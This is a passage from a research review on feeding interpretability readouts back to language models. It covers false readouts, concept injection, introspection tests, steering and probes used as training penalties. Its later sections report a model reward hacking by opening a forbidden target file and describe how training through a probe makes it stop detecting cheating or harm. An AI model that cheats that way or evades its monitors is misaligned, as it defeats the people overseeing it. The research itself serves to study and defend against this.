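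| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Wrong steering, unlabelled | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| *Structured format:* | | | |
| Wrong steering, unlabelled | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Wrong steering, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Wrong steering, falsely labelled as the right one | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

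Examples from the wrong state pulled all three models' predictions towards that state. With eight examples, the pull rose to between 0.11 and 0.18. In one extreme case, Llama saw examples from fear steering and then had to predict its answer under joy steering. It wrote that it was experiencing "a mix of anxiety and excitement", almost exactly what it had written under fear steering.

The last three rows come from prompts with a structured answer format, so they are comparable only with one another. When the prompt stated which steering had produced the examples and which one the question was about, the pull fell to roughly zero. That prompt also included an instruction to ignore the content of the examples, so the label may not explain the whole drop. In separate tests, however, a label that only named the true source also left little pull. False labels produced the largest pull in Gemma,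 but in Llama the pull was smaller with a false label than with none.

These effects are small. A prediction identical to the correct answer would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96, depending on the model. Even for Llama, wrong examples moved the prediction only about 14 per cent of the distance between that score and zero. Scores without examples were already close to zero. The models' predictions were then barely more similar to their own joy answers than to their anger answers, so there was very little accuracy for misleading examples to reduce.

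The steering was also off when the models wrote these reports, so they had no unusual state to detect. The experiment therefore can't show that misleading examples would override information in a model's current activations. It does show that a model's account of itself can come from the surrounding text, and that naming the source of an example reduces the copying. An engineer who includes old readouts in Claude's prompt should at least label each one with the program it came from.

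### Explanations of a different forecast

Only one of these studies, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used a truly mismatched message, taken from another case. It tested written explanations of a small program that predicted a household's electricity use for the following week. A standard method called SHAP calculated how much each input had raised or lowered the forecast, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned those numbers into prose.

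The same two language models, rather than people, then read the explanations. For each of 60 weeks, they judged whether the forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. They always saw the forecast, its inputs, the SHAP values and the program's usual accuracy, with either no explanation, the real one, or an explanation of another week's forecast.

Accuracy was 0.450 with no explanation, 0.458 with the mismatched one and 0.479 with the real one. In the terms used for readouts, the format effect was 0.8 percentage points and the content effect was 2.1 points. Neither was statistically significant, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include both a useful benefit and a moderate harm.

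The task may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. Twenty-nine of the 60 forecasts had medium errors, so a judge that always answered "medium" would have scored 0.483, slightly more than the judges scored with the real explanations. The explanations also mostly restated numbers the judges could already see. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar result when they added readouts to a transcript that already contained the likely cause of a behaviour.

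Lukassen and colleagues emphasise confidence more than accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever it said. The figures are compatible with that, but the increase from mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance. In another of their experiments, adding a real explanation to the same information did not significantly increase confidence.

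A stronger effect appeared when the forecasts were unreliable. The experimenters altered the program's data on past electricity use, making the figures too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, and then generated explanations of the resulting forecasts. These explanations accurately described how the program had used the misleading data. The judges had to classify each forecast as reliable or unreliable.

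| Forecasts | Correct without an explanation | Correct with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (reliable) | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Altered inputs (unreliable) | 30.0% | 15.0% |

With explanations, judges detected half as many of the unreliable forecasts. They were also slightly more likely to accept the normal ones, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. In both rows, an explanation roughly tripled the fitted odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable. The judges therefore seem to have become more accepting in general, without becoming much worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. This looks like a format effect, but the experiment had no mismatched explanations to confirm it.

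An accurate readout of a mistaken activation carries a similar risk. If Claude had represented the faulty loop as correct and then received the readout "a Python function that sums every item in the list", the fluent description might make Claude less likely to recheck the loop.

### When models follow a false report

Models sometimes ignore false reports, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it kept its own sum, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492.

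NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude was still reading the question. Claude's own result and the tool's false one both contributed to Claude's answer, but its own contributed more strongly.

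That is one transcript, but Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models. When a calculator appeared to return the false claim, Llama mentioned the error in only 3.3 per cent of problems but gave the right final answer in 86.7 per cent. Like Claude, it mostly discarded the bad number without comment, so an experimenter who looked only for explicit objections would have missed this.

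Chen and colleagues then used false claims to try to mislead models on problems the models had already solved correctly. When the claim came from a user, a tool or the system's memory, Qwen and Llama adopted it in at most 3.3 per cent of cases, about as often as they gave the same false answer without the claim. When the claim appeared among Qwen's own thoughts, its final answer followed the claim 83.3 per cent of the time.

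The last figure is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where Qwen answered 76.7 per cent of problems correctly even though its thoughts contained a false step. The two experiments used different problems and prompts, so the size of the gap between internal and external claims is uncertain. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with an older result by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?* When they asked a small Mistral model to remove toxic language from its text, its responses depended more on its own written reasoning than on feedback from another model.

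A single sentence can greatly weaken a model's resistance to external claims. When Qwen was also told to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the share of false claims it adopted rose from 3.3 to 70 per cent. The wording around a readout could have the same effect. "An interpretability tool measured the following in your activations" presents the readout as a measurement without ordering Claude to believe it, and nobody has tested how much that framing alone increases trust.

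In most cases where models ignored false reports, they could check the claims. Claude could add the numbers itself, and Qwen could recalculate 5 × 16. Qwen and Llama also resisted false claims in logic puzzles that required several steps of reasoning, so the check doesn't have to be quick arithmetic. Qwen3-VL-8B, which usually kept its correct counts after a message that they were "definitely wrong", could look at the image again. The weaker InternVL2-1B changed more than half of its correct answers after a similar message, so having the evidence isn't enough if the model can't use it well.

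Models were easier to mislead when they had little to check a report against. In Shen's study, neither model could calculate whether a medical trial would finish, and reversed evidence misled deepseek-v4-flash more than GPT-5.6-terra, which may have known more about medical trials. In Szeider's experiment, the models apparently could not check whether a tool had cleared any internal caches, and their ratings moved in the direction the tool's description implied.

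These comparisons involve different models and tasks, so they can't establish that the ability to check a claim causes the difference. An experimenter could test this by giving a model true and false readouts, in fixed wording, about programs whose bugs range from obvious to very hard to find. If checking protects the model, false readouts should do the most harm on the programs whose bugs are hardest to find.

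Claude's ability to catch a false readout would also depend on what the readout says. Claude can check "ERROR" by rereading the code, but it can't check "the model is hiding a bug" the same way, because that is a claim about its own state. Experiments have found little sign that models have privileged access to such states, so a false readout of this kind may be especially hard for Claude to reject. Even readouts about the code involve a trade-off, because Claude would benefit most from one about a bug it couldn't find alone, and it would also be least likely to notice if that readout was false.

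## Experiments that change activations directly

When an engineer adds a false readout to the prompt, Claude can see that a tool or a user supplied it and can compare it with the code. If the engineer instead adds the pattern for "ERROR" to Claude's activations, nothing in the conversation shows that anyone intervened, and the later layers process the altered activation like any other.

Most experiments of this kind use concept injection, with a concept that has nothing to do with the text.

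### Making and adding a concept vector

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in several versions of Claude. To obtain the pattern for "bread", Lindsey sent the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activation at the last token before the reply. Repeating this with other words gives an average activation, and the concept vector is the difference:

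$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} h_w$$

Here $h_c$ is the activation for the chosen word, and the sum covers $N$ other words. Subtracting the average removes whatever all these requests have in common. If an activation had only three numbers, (2, 7, 1) for "bread" and (2, 3, 1) on average, the vector would be (0, 4, 0). The experimenter then steers with this vector at a chosen layer. Steering at a strength of 2 raises the activation's second number by 8.

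The vector comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so adding it elsewhere can falsely signal that the model was about to do so there too. The signal also affects later tokens, because a language model uses its stored activations for earlier tokens whenever it processes a new one. An experimenter can therefore influence later text by altering the activations on only one sentence. The vector may also carry unintended meanings, which are hard to rule out.

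### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then prefilled the model's reply, writing a random word such as "bread" in place of the model's own answer, and asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test but added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the text before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to claim it had meant to say "bread", and invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

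The full test used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging whether the model disowned each word. Injecting the matching concept made models disown the word less often than injecting nothing or injecting a random concept, which served as a mismatched readout. Injecting the matching concept after the forced reply, while the model was reading the question about that reply, had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

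The scoring was somewhat generous because it didn't count an answer as disowning the word if the model claimed the word and then backed away from the claim. This happened in one of Lindsey's examples.

The controls show that the model used its earlier activations when judging whether the word was its own, but not that it used a stored intention. It might instead have recomputed which word suited the sentence, using activations that now suggested bread. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two.

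Either way, a false internal signal led the model to endorse an output it hadn't produced. Strengthening the wrong pattern while Claude reads the buggy program could likewise make Claude defend a wrong description of the program, though nobody has tested this.

Models can also disown text without consulting any earlier state. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model disowned a prefilled passage because spaces were missing after some punctuation, although it accepted that it might produce such content. Lindsey's comparison avoids this problem because the visible text was the same with and without the injection.

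### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

In another test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought and name the injected concept in a coherent answer. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

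In some failed trials, the injected concept affected the model's answer without the model reporting it. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another trial described by Lindsey, the model reported the injection only after writing "amphitheaters" mid-sentence.

The prompt also made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, it said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. But only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. A model doing ordinary work would not have injections explained to it either, so it would probably miss most changes to its activations.

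Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept, and counted only coherent answers when calculating detection rates.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
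| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen's two best results came from different layers, and so from different sets of trials. But both models were much worse at naming than at detection.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it usually guessed "apple", and its other wrong guesses were also mostly concrete, pleasant words. If it had partial access to the planted concept, its mistakes should instead have been related to that concept. "Apple" seems to be close to a default for this model. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent.

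Qwen may also have named some concepts correctly without inspecting its activations. Steering towards a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, so Qwen could name the concept without first identifying it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it identified the concept much less often.

Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's usual early reply to the explanation of the experiment, "Ok", with the name of the concept they would inject, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. Even with such an odd word in the conversation, neither model reported an injection when there was none. The researchers conclude that models detect that something is unusual, then work out what it was by other means.

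Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations changed its answer about the number of legs without Claude having to identify the swap. Steering can therefore influence a model with the content of a readout even if the model couldn't report what it had received.

### When the prompt explains introspection

If an injection continues while the model answers, the model can use both the ongoing disturbance and its own altered words as clues. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed both clues in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They then switched the injection off and asked the model whether a concept had been injected.

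With no further explanation, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the experimenters added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information in earlier activations can reach later tokens, the probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one.

The other conditions don't suggest that the model needed an accurate account of its own workings. In the results above, the prompt correctly stated that the experimenters had changed activations. Averaging accuracy on trials with and without an injection gives about 70 per cent, where chance is 50. With the same document, accuracy was 84 per cent when the prompt wrongly stated that someone had retrained the model's weights. It was also 84 per cent when the prompt vaguely asked whether a concept seemed salient and meaningless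 filler text replaced the document.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than chance. The prompt's wording clearly matters a great deal, and it seems to matter much more than whether the prompt is true.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried to identify the injected concept. They gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and applied the logit lens near the end of its 64 layers. In the best condition, this readout identified "programming" almost always and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". So the activations still carried information about some of the concepts after the injection had ended.

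That is in tension with the idea that detection has no content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the design can't distinguish recognition from the ordinary effect of steering, which makes words related to the concept more likely. With "programming" on the list, steering could easily lead the model to choose that word without recognizing the concept. I think this objection is fair, though the information is still real.

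The results from the last few layers matter more for feedback. After an injection, the logit lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100 per cent at around layer 60, but the final layers reduced it sharply. In trials where their models answered "no", Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value. In both experiments, the models' activations contained a signal that their answers didn't reflect. Returning a readout might help in such cases, but neither experiment did this.

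### A bias towards yes

To test whether injections make a model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no". The rate of "yes" did not rise.

This control can miss a real bias, however. Let $z$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If those are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is

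$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an injection adds 4 to $z$, the log-odds of "yes", whatever the question. On a question with an obvious answer, such as whether the Moon is made of cheese, $z$ might start at −10. The probability of "yes" would then rise from 0.005 to 0.25 per cent, which is too small a change to notice. On an unfamiliar question about injected thoughts, $z$ might start at −2. The same injection would raise the probability from 12 to 88 per cent, so a general bias towards "yes" would look as if the model had detected the injection.

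A fairer test compares the change in $z$ itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small open models, stronger injections increased the general bias towards answering "yes" but not the sensitivity to injections. It acknowledges that larger models may not have this problem.

An informal replication with 14 open models found that, on average, injections shifted $z$ by about as much on factual questions as on the detection question, but models differed widely, in both directions. In a test close to a comparison of true and mismatched readouts, the same experimenter asked about one named concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model leaned significantly more towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the named one.

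Lederman and Mahowald asked stranger questions, whose answers may be less fixed in advance. At the layer where Qwen detected the most injections, a strong injection led it to say in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected injections into itself more often than this at the same settings, so a bias towards "yes" probably explains only part of its detection rate there. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

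The bias also complicates the 39.9 per cent result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift in answers to plain factual questions, but a shift of up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, answers to those questions shifted more than answers to the introspection question.

Newer designs avoid yes-or-no questions. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the experimenters add a concept vector to at most one of them. The model must give that token's label or answer "none". A bias towards "yes" might make the model less likely to answer "none", but it can't help the model pick the right token. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) argues similarly for asking which of several sentences was affected. A correct answer could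 still mean only that one activation stood out from its neighbours.

### Telling an injection from a changed prompt

A model may notice something unusual without knowing that anyone has altered its activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a condition in which they used only a prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to it. This prompt may well make the activations unusual, but nobody has injected anything into them.

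Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often called these prompts injections when the only options were an injection or no intervention. The experimenters then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three.

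These models seem to react to something irregular, whether it is in the prompt or in their activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may do better. But a model that can't distinguish a strange prompt from a strange activation has little basis for recognizing that a false signal was added from outside and rejecting it.

### Recovery from off-topic steering

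A model could also resist a false signal by noticing its effects. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 38 requests for explanations. They strengthened an unrelated SAE feature at every token as the models answered, and set the strength of each feature so that a model's first attempt would score 30 out of 100 on average.

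In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the experimenters steered it towards the topic of body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75, although the second still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

Llama restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in fewer than 1 per cent. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures leave out any silent recovery. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

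Instructing Llama to stop and get back on track if it drifted off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent and its recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. With or without the instruction, about half the restarts led to a better answer, so the instruction made restarts more frequent but no more likely to succeed.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether these restarts were evidence that Llama had detected the interference in its activations. They took the opening text of steered responses that had recovered, prefilled it as the start of a reply from the same model without steering, and let the model continue.

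| | Restarted | Restarts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steering still active | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Same kind of text, no steering | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |

Steering made Llama less likely to restart and less likely to succeed when it did. The unsteered model had no interference to detect, so reading its own off-topic words was enough to prompt a restart. These results are a problem for anyone hoping that a model will correct the effects of a false signal while that signal is still present.

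McKenzie and colleagues argue that the preceding text doesn't fully explain what Llama writes after a restart. For 447 recoveries, they compared the relevance of three continuations, all written under steering. The continuation scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering. The text Llama had actually written after correcting itself scored 54.5, so on-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

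The other half could come from some internal resistance to steering, or from the correction being more helpful context than an ordinary on-topic passage. Selection may also explain part of it. All 447 cases were recoveries, which the experimenters chose because the later attempt was better. They applied no such filter to the other two continuations.

Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence that internal features contribute to recovery. The experimenters identified 26 SAE features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Holding those features at zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing random features did not reduce it. But the 26 features could be helping Llama recognise off-topic text rather than monitor its activations for interference.

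Resistance to steering is not always desirable. If an engineer strengthened "ERROR" because Claude had missed a real bug, Claude might treat the resulting text as a distraction and return to its original, mistaken description. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish useful from harmful steering.

### Steering that looked like calibration

Engineers often hope to use steering to make a model decline when it doesn't know an answer. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested whether SAE features could make Qwen3.6-27B well calibrated, so that it would answer questions about people or places it knows and decline the rest.

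The best single feature separated known from unknown entities fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.814, and an ordinary probe reached 0.887. But steering with that feature did not change when the model declined to answer.

Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3 per cent of the total. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of removing random sets of the same size. By the usual standard, this result passed a demanding control, and removing the features looked like a way to improve calibration.

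A judge model then checked whether the answers were correct. For entities that the model supposedly knew, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 per cent and correct answers had fallen from 8 per cent to zero. The remainder, presumably mostly refusals, had fallen from 30 to 23 per cent. Without this check, fewer refusals about known entities would count as better calibration, even though the model was inventing more answers.

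The random control showed that these particular features mattered, but not that removing them had the intended effect. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on a truth probe had a related problem, since removing features could change the probe's score a lot but the model's answers very little. In Vicentino's experiment, the model's behaviour did change, but for the worse. Even before any intervention, that model answered only 8 per cent of questions about known entities correctly, so there was little accuracy to preserve.

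### Using readouts to build a steering vector

The most practical system of this kind is REVEAL (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to improve small open models on long tasks that involve using tools. It uses readouts to help select which past events go into a steering vector. It doesn't use them to choose when to steer, because it adds the same vector before every response.

To build the vector, REVEAL has a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, attempt each task four times and keeps the tasks with at least one success and one failure. It then passes the text of those attempts through the small model and records the small model's activations while it processes feedback, such as a tool's output, and the response that followed.

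REVEAL then calculates four measures for each event:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Update size | How much the activation changes across the feedback |
| Retention | How much of that change remains during the response |
| Verbal accessibility | How highly the J-lens ranks the words of the response just before it begins |
| Consistency | Whether the next piece of feedback changes the activation in a similar direction |

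It uses update size and verbal accessibility to pair events from successful attempts with comparable ones from failed attempts. Among these pairs, it keeps the half that differ most in retention and consistency. For each event, it calculates how the activation shifts between the end of the feedback and the response:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{\text{start}} + h_{\text{end}}) - h_{\text{before}}$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ is the activation just before the response, and the other two activations come from the response's first and last words. The steering vector is the average of $r_{\text{success}} - r_{\text{failure}}$ over the selected pairs, scaled to a length of 1. When the small model works on a task, the system adds half of this vector to the model's activation once before each response.

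Du and colleagues tested REVEAL on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 500 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with tools available. One baseline was a written instruction to learn from feedback and avoid repeating failed steps. Another was a simpler steering vector, built from successful and failed attempts without using the four measures to select events.

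| Model and test | Unaided | Written instruction | Simpler vector | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, Terminal-Bench | 33.7% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, Terminal-Bench | 20.2% | 14.6% | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Terminal-Bench | 3.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, HLE | 18.0% | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, HLE | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HLE | 7.8% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 12.0% |

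REVEAL had the highest score in every row. It also reduced the text Qwen had to process on Terminal-Bench from about 595,000 tokens per task to 144,000.

Only the comparison with the simpler vector bears on readouts, and REVEAL's gains over that vector are small. On Terminal-Bench, the gains are three tasks for Qwen, one for Gemma and three for GPT-OSS. A difference of that size in any one row could easily be due to chance, though chance is less likely to favour REVEAL in all six rows. The comparison also tests the whole selection procedure at once, so the J-lens's own contribution is unknown. The J-lens supplies only one of the four measures, and REVEAL uses that measure only to find comparable events.

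Another weakness is that the vectors came from attempts at tasks in the test sets used to evaluate them. For Terminal-Bench, they came from 124 attempts at 33 of the 89 tasks. The vector may encode something about those tasks instead of a general skill in using feedback, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on new tasks. The simpler vector had the same advantage, so the overlap casts more doubt on the gain over the unaided model than on the gain from selecting events.

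REVEAL couldn't easily become a live feedback channel in its present form. A system that had to decide before a response whether to steer would need REVEAL's readouts by then, but only the update size is available that early. Retention and verbal accessibility require the response, and consistency requires the feedback that comes after it.

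## Readouts used as training signals and guardrails

REVEAL adds a vector to a model's activations without changing its weights, so an engineer can undo the change by removing the vector. Training on a readout changes the weights. If Claude learns to report bugs because it was penalized whenever a probe detected one it hadn't mentioned, it will keep reporting them after the engineer removes the probe, even though it never received a score in its prompt.

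The same probe could instead act as a guardrail. A script would compare the probe's score with a threshold, then block the description or flag it for review. Claude's weights would stay the same, so the model would be just as likely to leave out the bug next time. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reports for TIME that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. This is a journalist's account, not Anthropic's documentation, and it doesn't include the probes' error rates or what happens to a flagged answer.

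A guardrail that misses a bad answer lets that one answer through, but if a probe used in training consistently misses one kind of bad answer, that kind keeps its full reward. The model can then learn to produce it more often.

### Penalising a model for opening a forbidden file

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, tested a probe as a penalty in a game where cheating paid. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to combine given numbers into a target number. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file called target.txt held the exact value, but the prompt told the model not to open it. A correct solution on attempt $n$ earned

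$$r = 0.8 + \frac{0.2}{n}$$

and a failure earned nothing. There was also a permitted route to full marks, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. The prompt didn't mention this, so the model had to discover it.

The experimenters measured the model's activations along a direction associated with cheating. One version of the direction came from a probe trained on forbidden and permitted tool calls in the game. Another was the difference between average activations on honest and dishonest solutions to general software tasks. Each run's score $s$ was its highest value at any token, expressed in standard deviations above or below the average of its group of 32 runs. The reward became

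$$r' = r - 0.4\,s$$

with a smaller weight than 0.4 when the rewards within a group varied little. As an invented example, a run that opened the file, solved the problem immediately and scored 1.5 would receive 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An honest run that needed two attempts and scored −0.5 would receive 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Training makes runs with above-average rewards more likely, so it would now favour the honest run.

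Without the penalty, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With the penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96 to 98 per cent by the end. A penalty of the same size based on a random direction had no such effect. The random direction works like a mismatched readout, so the improvement came from the content of the readout.

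The models then played chess, which they had not been trained on, with access to a forbidden file of best moves. The original model opened the file in 30 per cent of games and solved 26 per cent of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on the number game, it opened the file in 99 per cent of games and solved 1 per cent of the puzzles honestly. After training with the penalty, the models opened the file in at most 0.4 per cent of games and solved 48 to 71 per cent of the puzzles honestly.

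These effects are large, but the game suited the method. Opening a file is a distinct action, and honest play was rewarded as well as cheating. A script could also have detected the forbidden tool call from the text alone. Fel and colleagues tried removing every run that opened the file from training, which worked in only one of three repeats. They didn't report a penalty based directly on the tool call, so the activations may have added little that the text didn't already contain. Booth adds that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest current systems.

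A score for each answer can't help when no single answer looks wrong. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The model became more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, although a judge model found sycophancy in less than 1 per cent of the data. Penalising individual replies did no better than slowing the training down. What worked was a penalty on the model's use of its sycophancy direction $v$:

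$$\nu = \langle \nabla s(h), v \rangle \, \langle h, v \rangle$$

Here $s(h)$ is the strength of the model's preference for one reply over the other, and $\nabla s(h)$ is how that preference changes with the activation $h$. The product is large when the activation contains a lot of the sycophancy direction and the preference depends on that direction. Penalising $\nu^2$ kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved most of the gains on other benchmarks. The model could still represent sycophancy, as long as its preferences didn't depend on it.

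### Changing the answer or disabling the probe

A falling score on a probe for cheating shows only that the probe responds less often. The model may have stopped cheating, found a form of cheating that the probe misses, or continued the same cheating with activations that the probe no longer responds to. Training on the score rewards all three outcomes, and the engineer can no longer use the probe to tell them apart. Many researchers therefore object to training on readouts at all.

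The mathematics shows where the pressure on the activations comes from. Let $c(\tau)$ be the probe's score on a text $\tau$, and let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes that text. The average score changes with the weights as follows:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}\big[c(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, c(\tau)\big]$$

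The term with $\log \pi_\theta$ changes which texts the model writes. The term $\nabla_\theta\, c$ changes the score of a given text by altering the activations the model computes for it. An engineer can drop $\nabla_\theta\, c$ by treating the score as a constant, as in standard reinforcement learning.

Fel and colleagues compared training with and without that term. They also ran an experiment on harmful requests, using two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and replacing the task reward with an interpretability score. The table shows how well probes worked afterwards. For the forbidden file, the figures are balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

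| Probe tested | Forbidden file: accuracy | Harmful answers: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, after training with $\nabla_\theta\, c$ | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original probe, after training on the score as a reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| New probe, after training with $\nabla_\theta\, c$ | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Adding a gradient through the probe to an otherwise unchanged training method lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. This is good evidence that the gradient caused the drop, although each result comes from a single run. After 400 updates, one original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

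The new probes show that the information was still in the activations. But fitting a new probe requires fresh labelled examples, so the engineer needs another way to identify the behaviour. Both checks also used texts that the trained models hadn't written. The checks show that the models still represented familiar examples of cheating and harm, but not that a probe would recognise new kinds of either.

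Updating the probe continually during training can create a different problem, in which the network keeps using information that a linear probe can barely detect. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located and removed the direction that encoded an unwanted input. When they did this every 20 steps or more, the information returned along a new direction that a linear probe could read. When they did it every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the information almost perfectly. The network was still using the input, because its accuracy was 80 per cent and could have been at most 65 per cent without it. The result comes from a single run of this small network.

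### Protecting the readout from the reward

The objection is weaker if the reward can't alter the representations that the tool reads. Human compassion may be an example. A person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain apparently turns a belief into a penalty. Yet people don't usually escape the distress by losing the ability to recognise suffering. One explanation is that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, using failed predictions to change beliefs and rewards to change desires. Distress may then motivate someone to help without directly pushing them to believe that the friend is fine.

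Applied to AI, this suggests that the reward should not directly update the system that the tool reads, and that this system should keep learning from something that makes it accurate. This separation removes the direct pressure to create a blind spot, but the model can still exploit an existing one. If it already deceives occasionally in a way that the tool misses, reward will make that deception more frequent.

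Current language models don't separate what they represent from what they do, because the same weights determine both. An engineer could try to restrict the reward's updates to the weights responsible for goals, but it isn't clear that such weights exist. A simpler approximation is to compute the score from a frozen copy of the model that reads the trained model's text. Training can't alter the copy, but this also means the copy can't adapt to new kinds of text.

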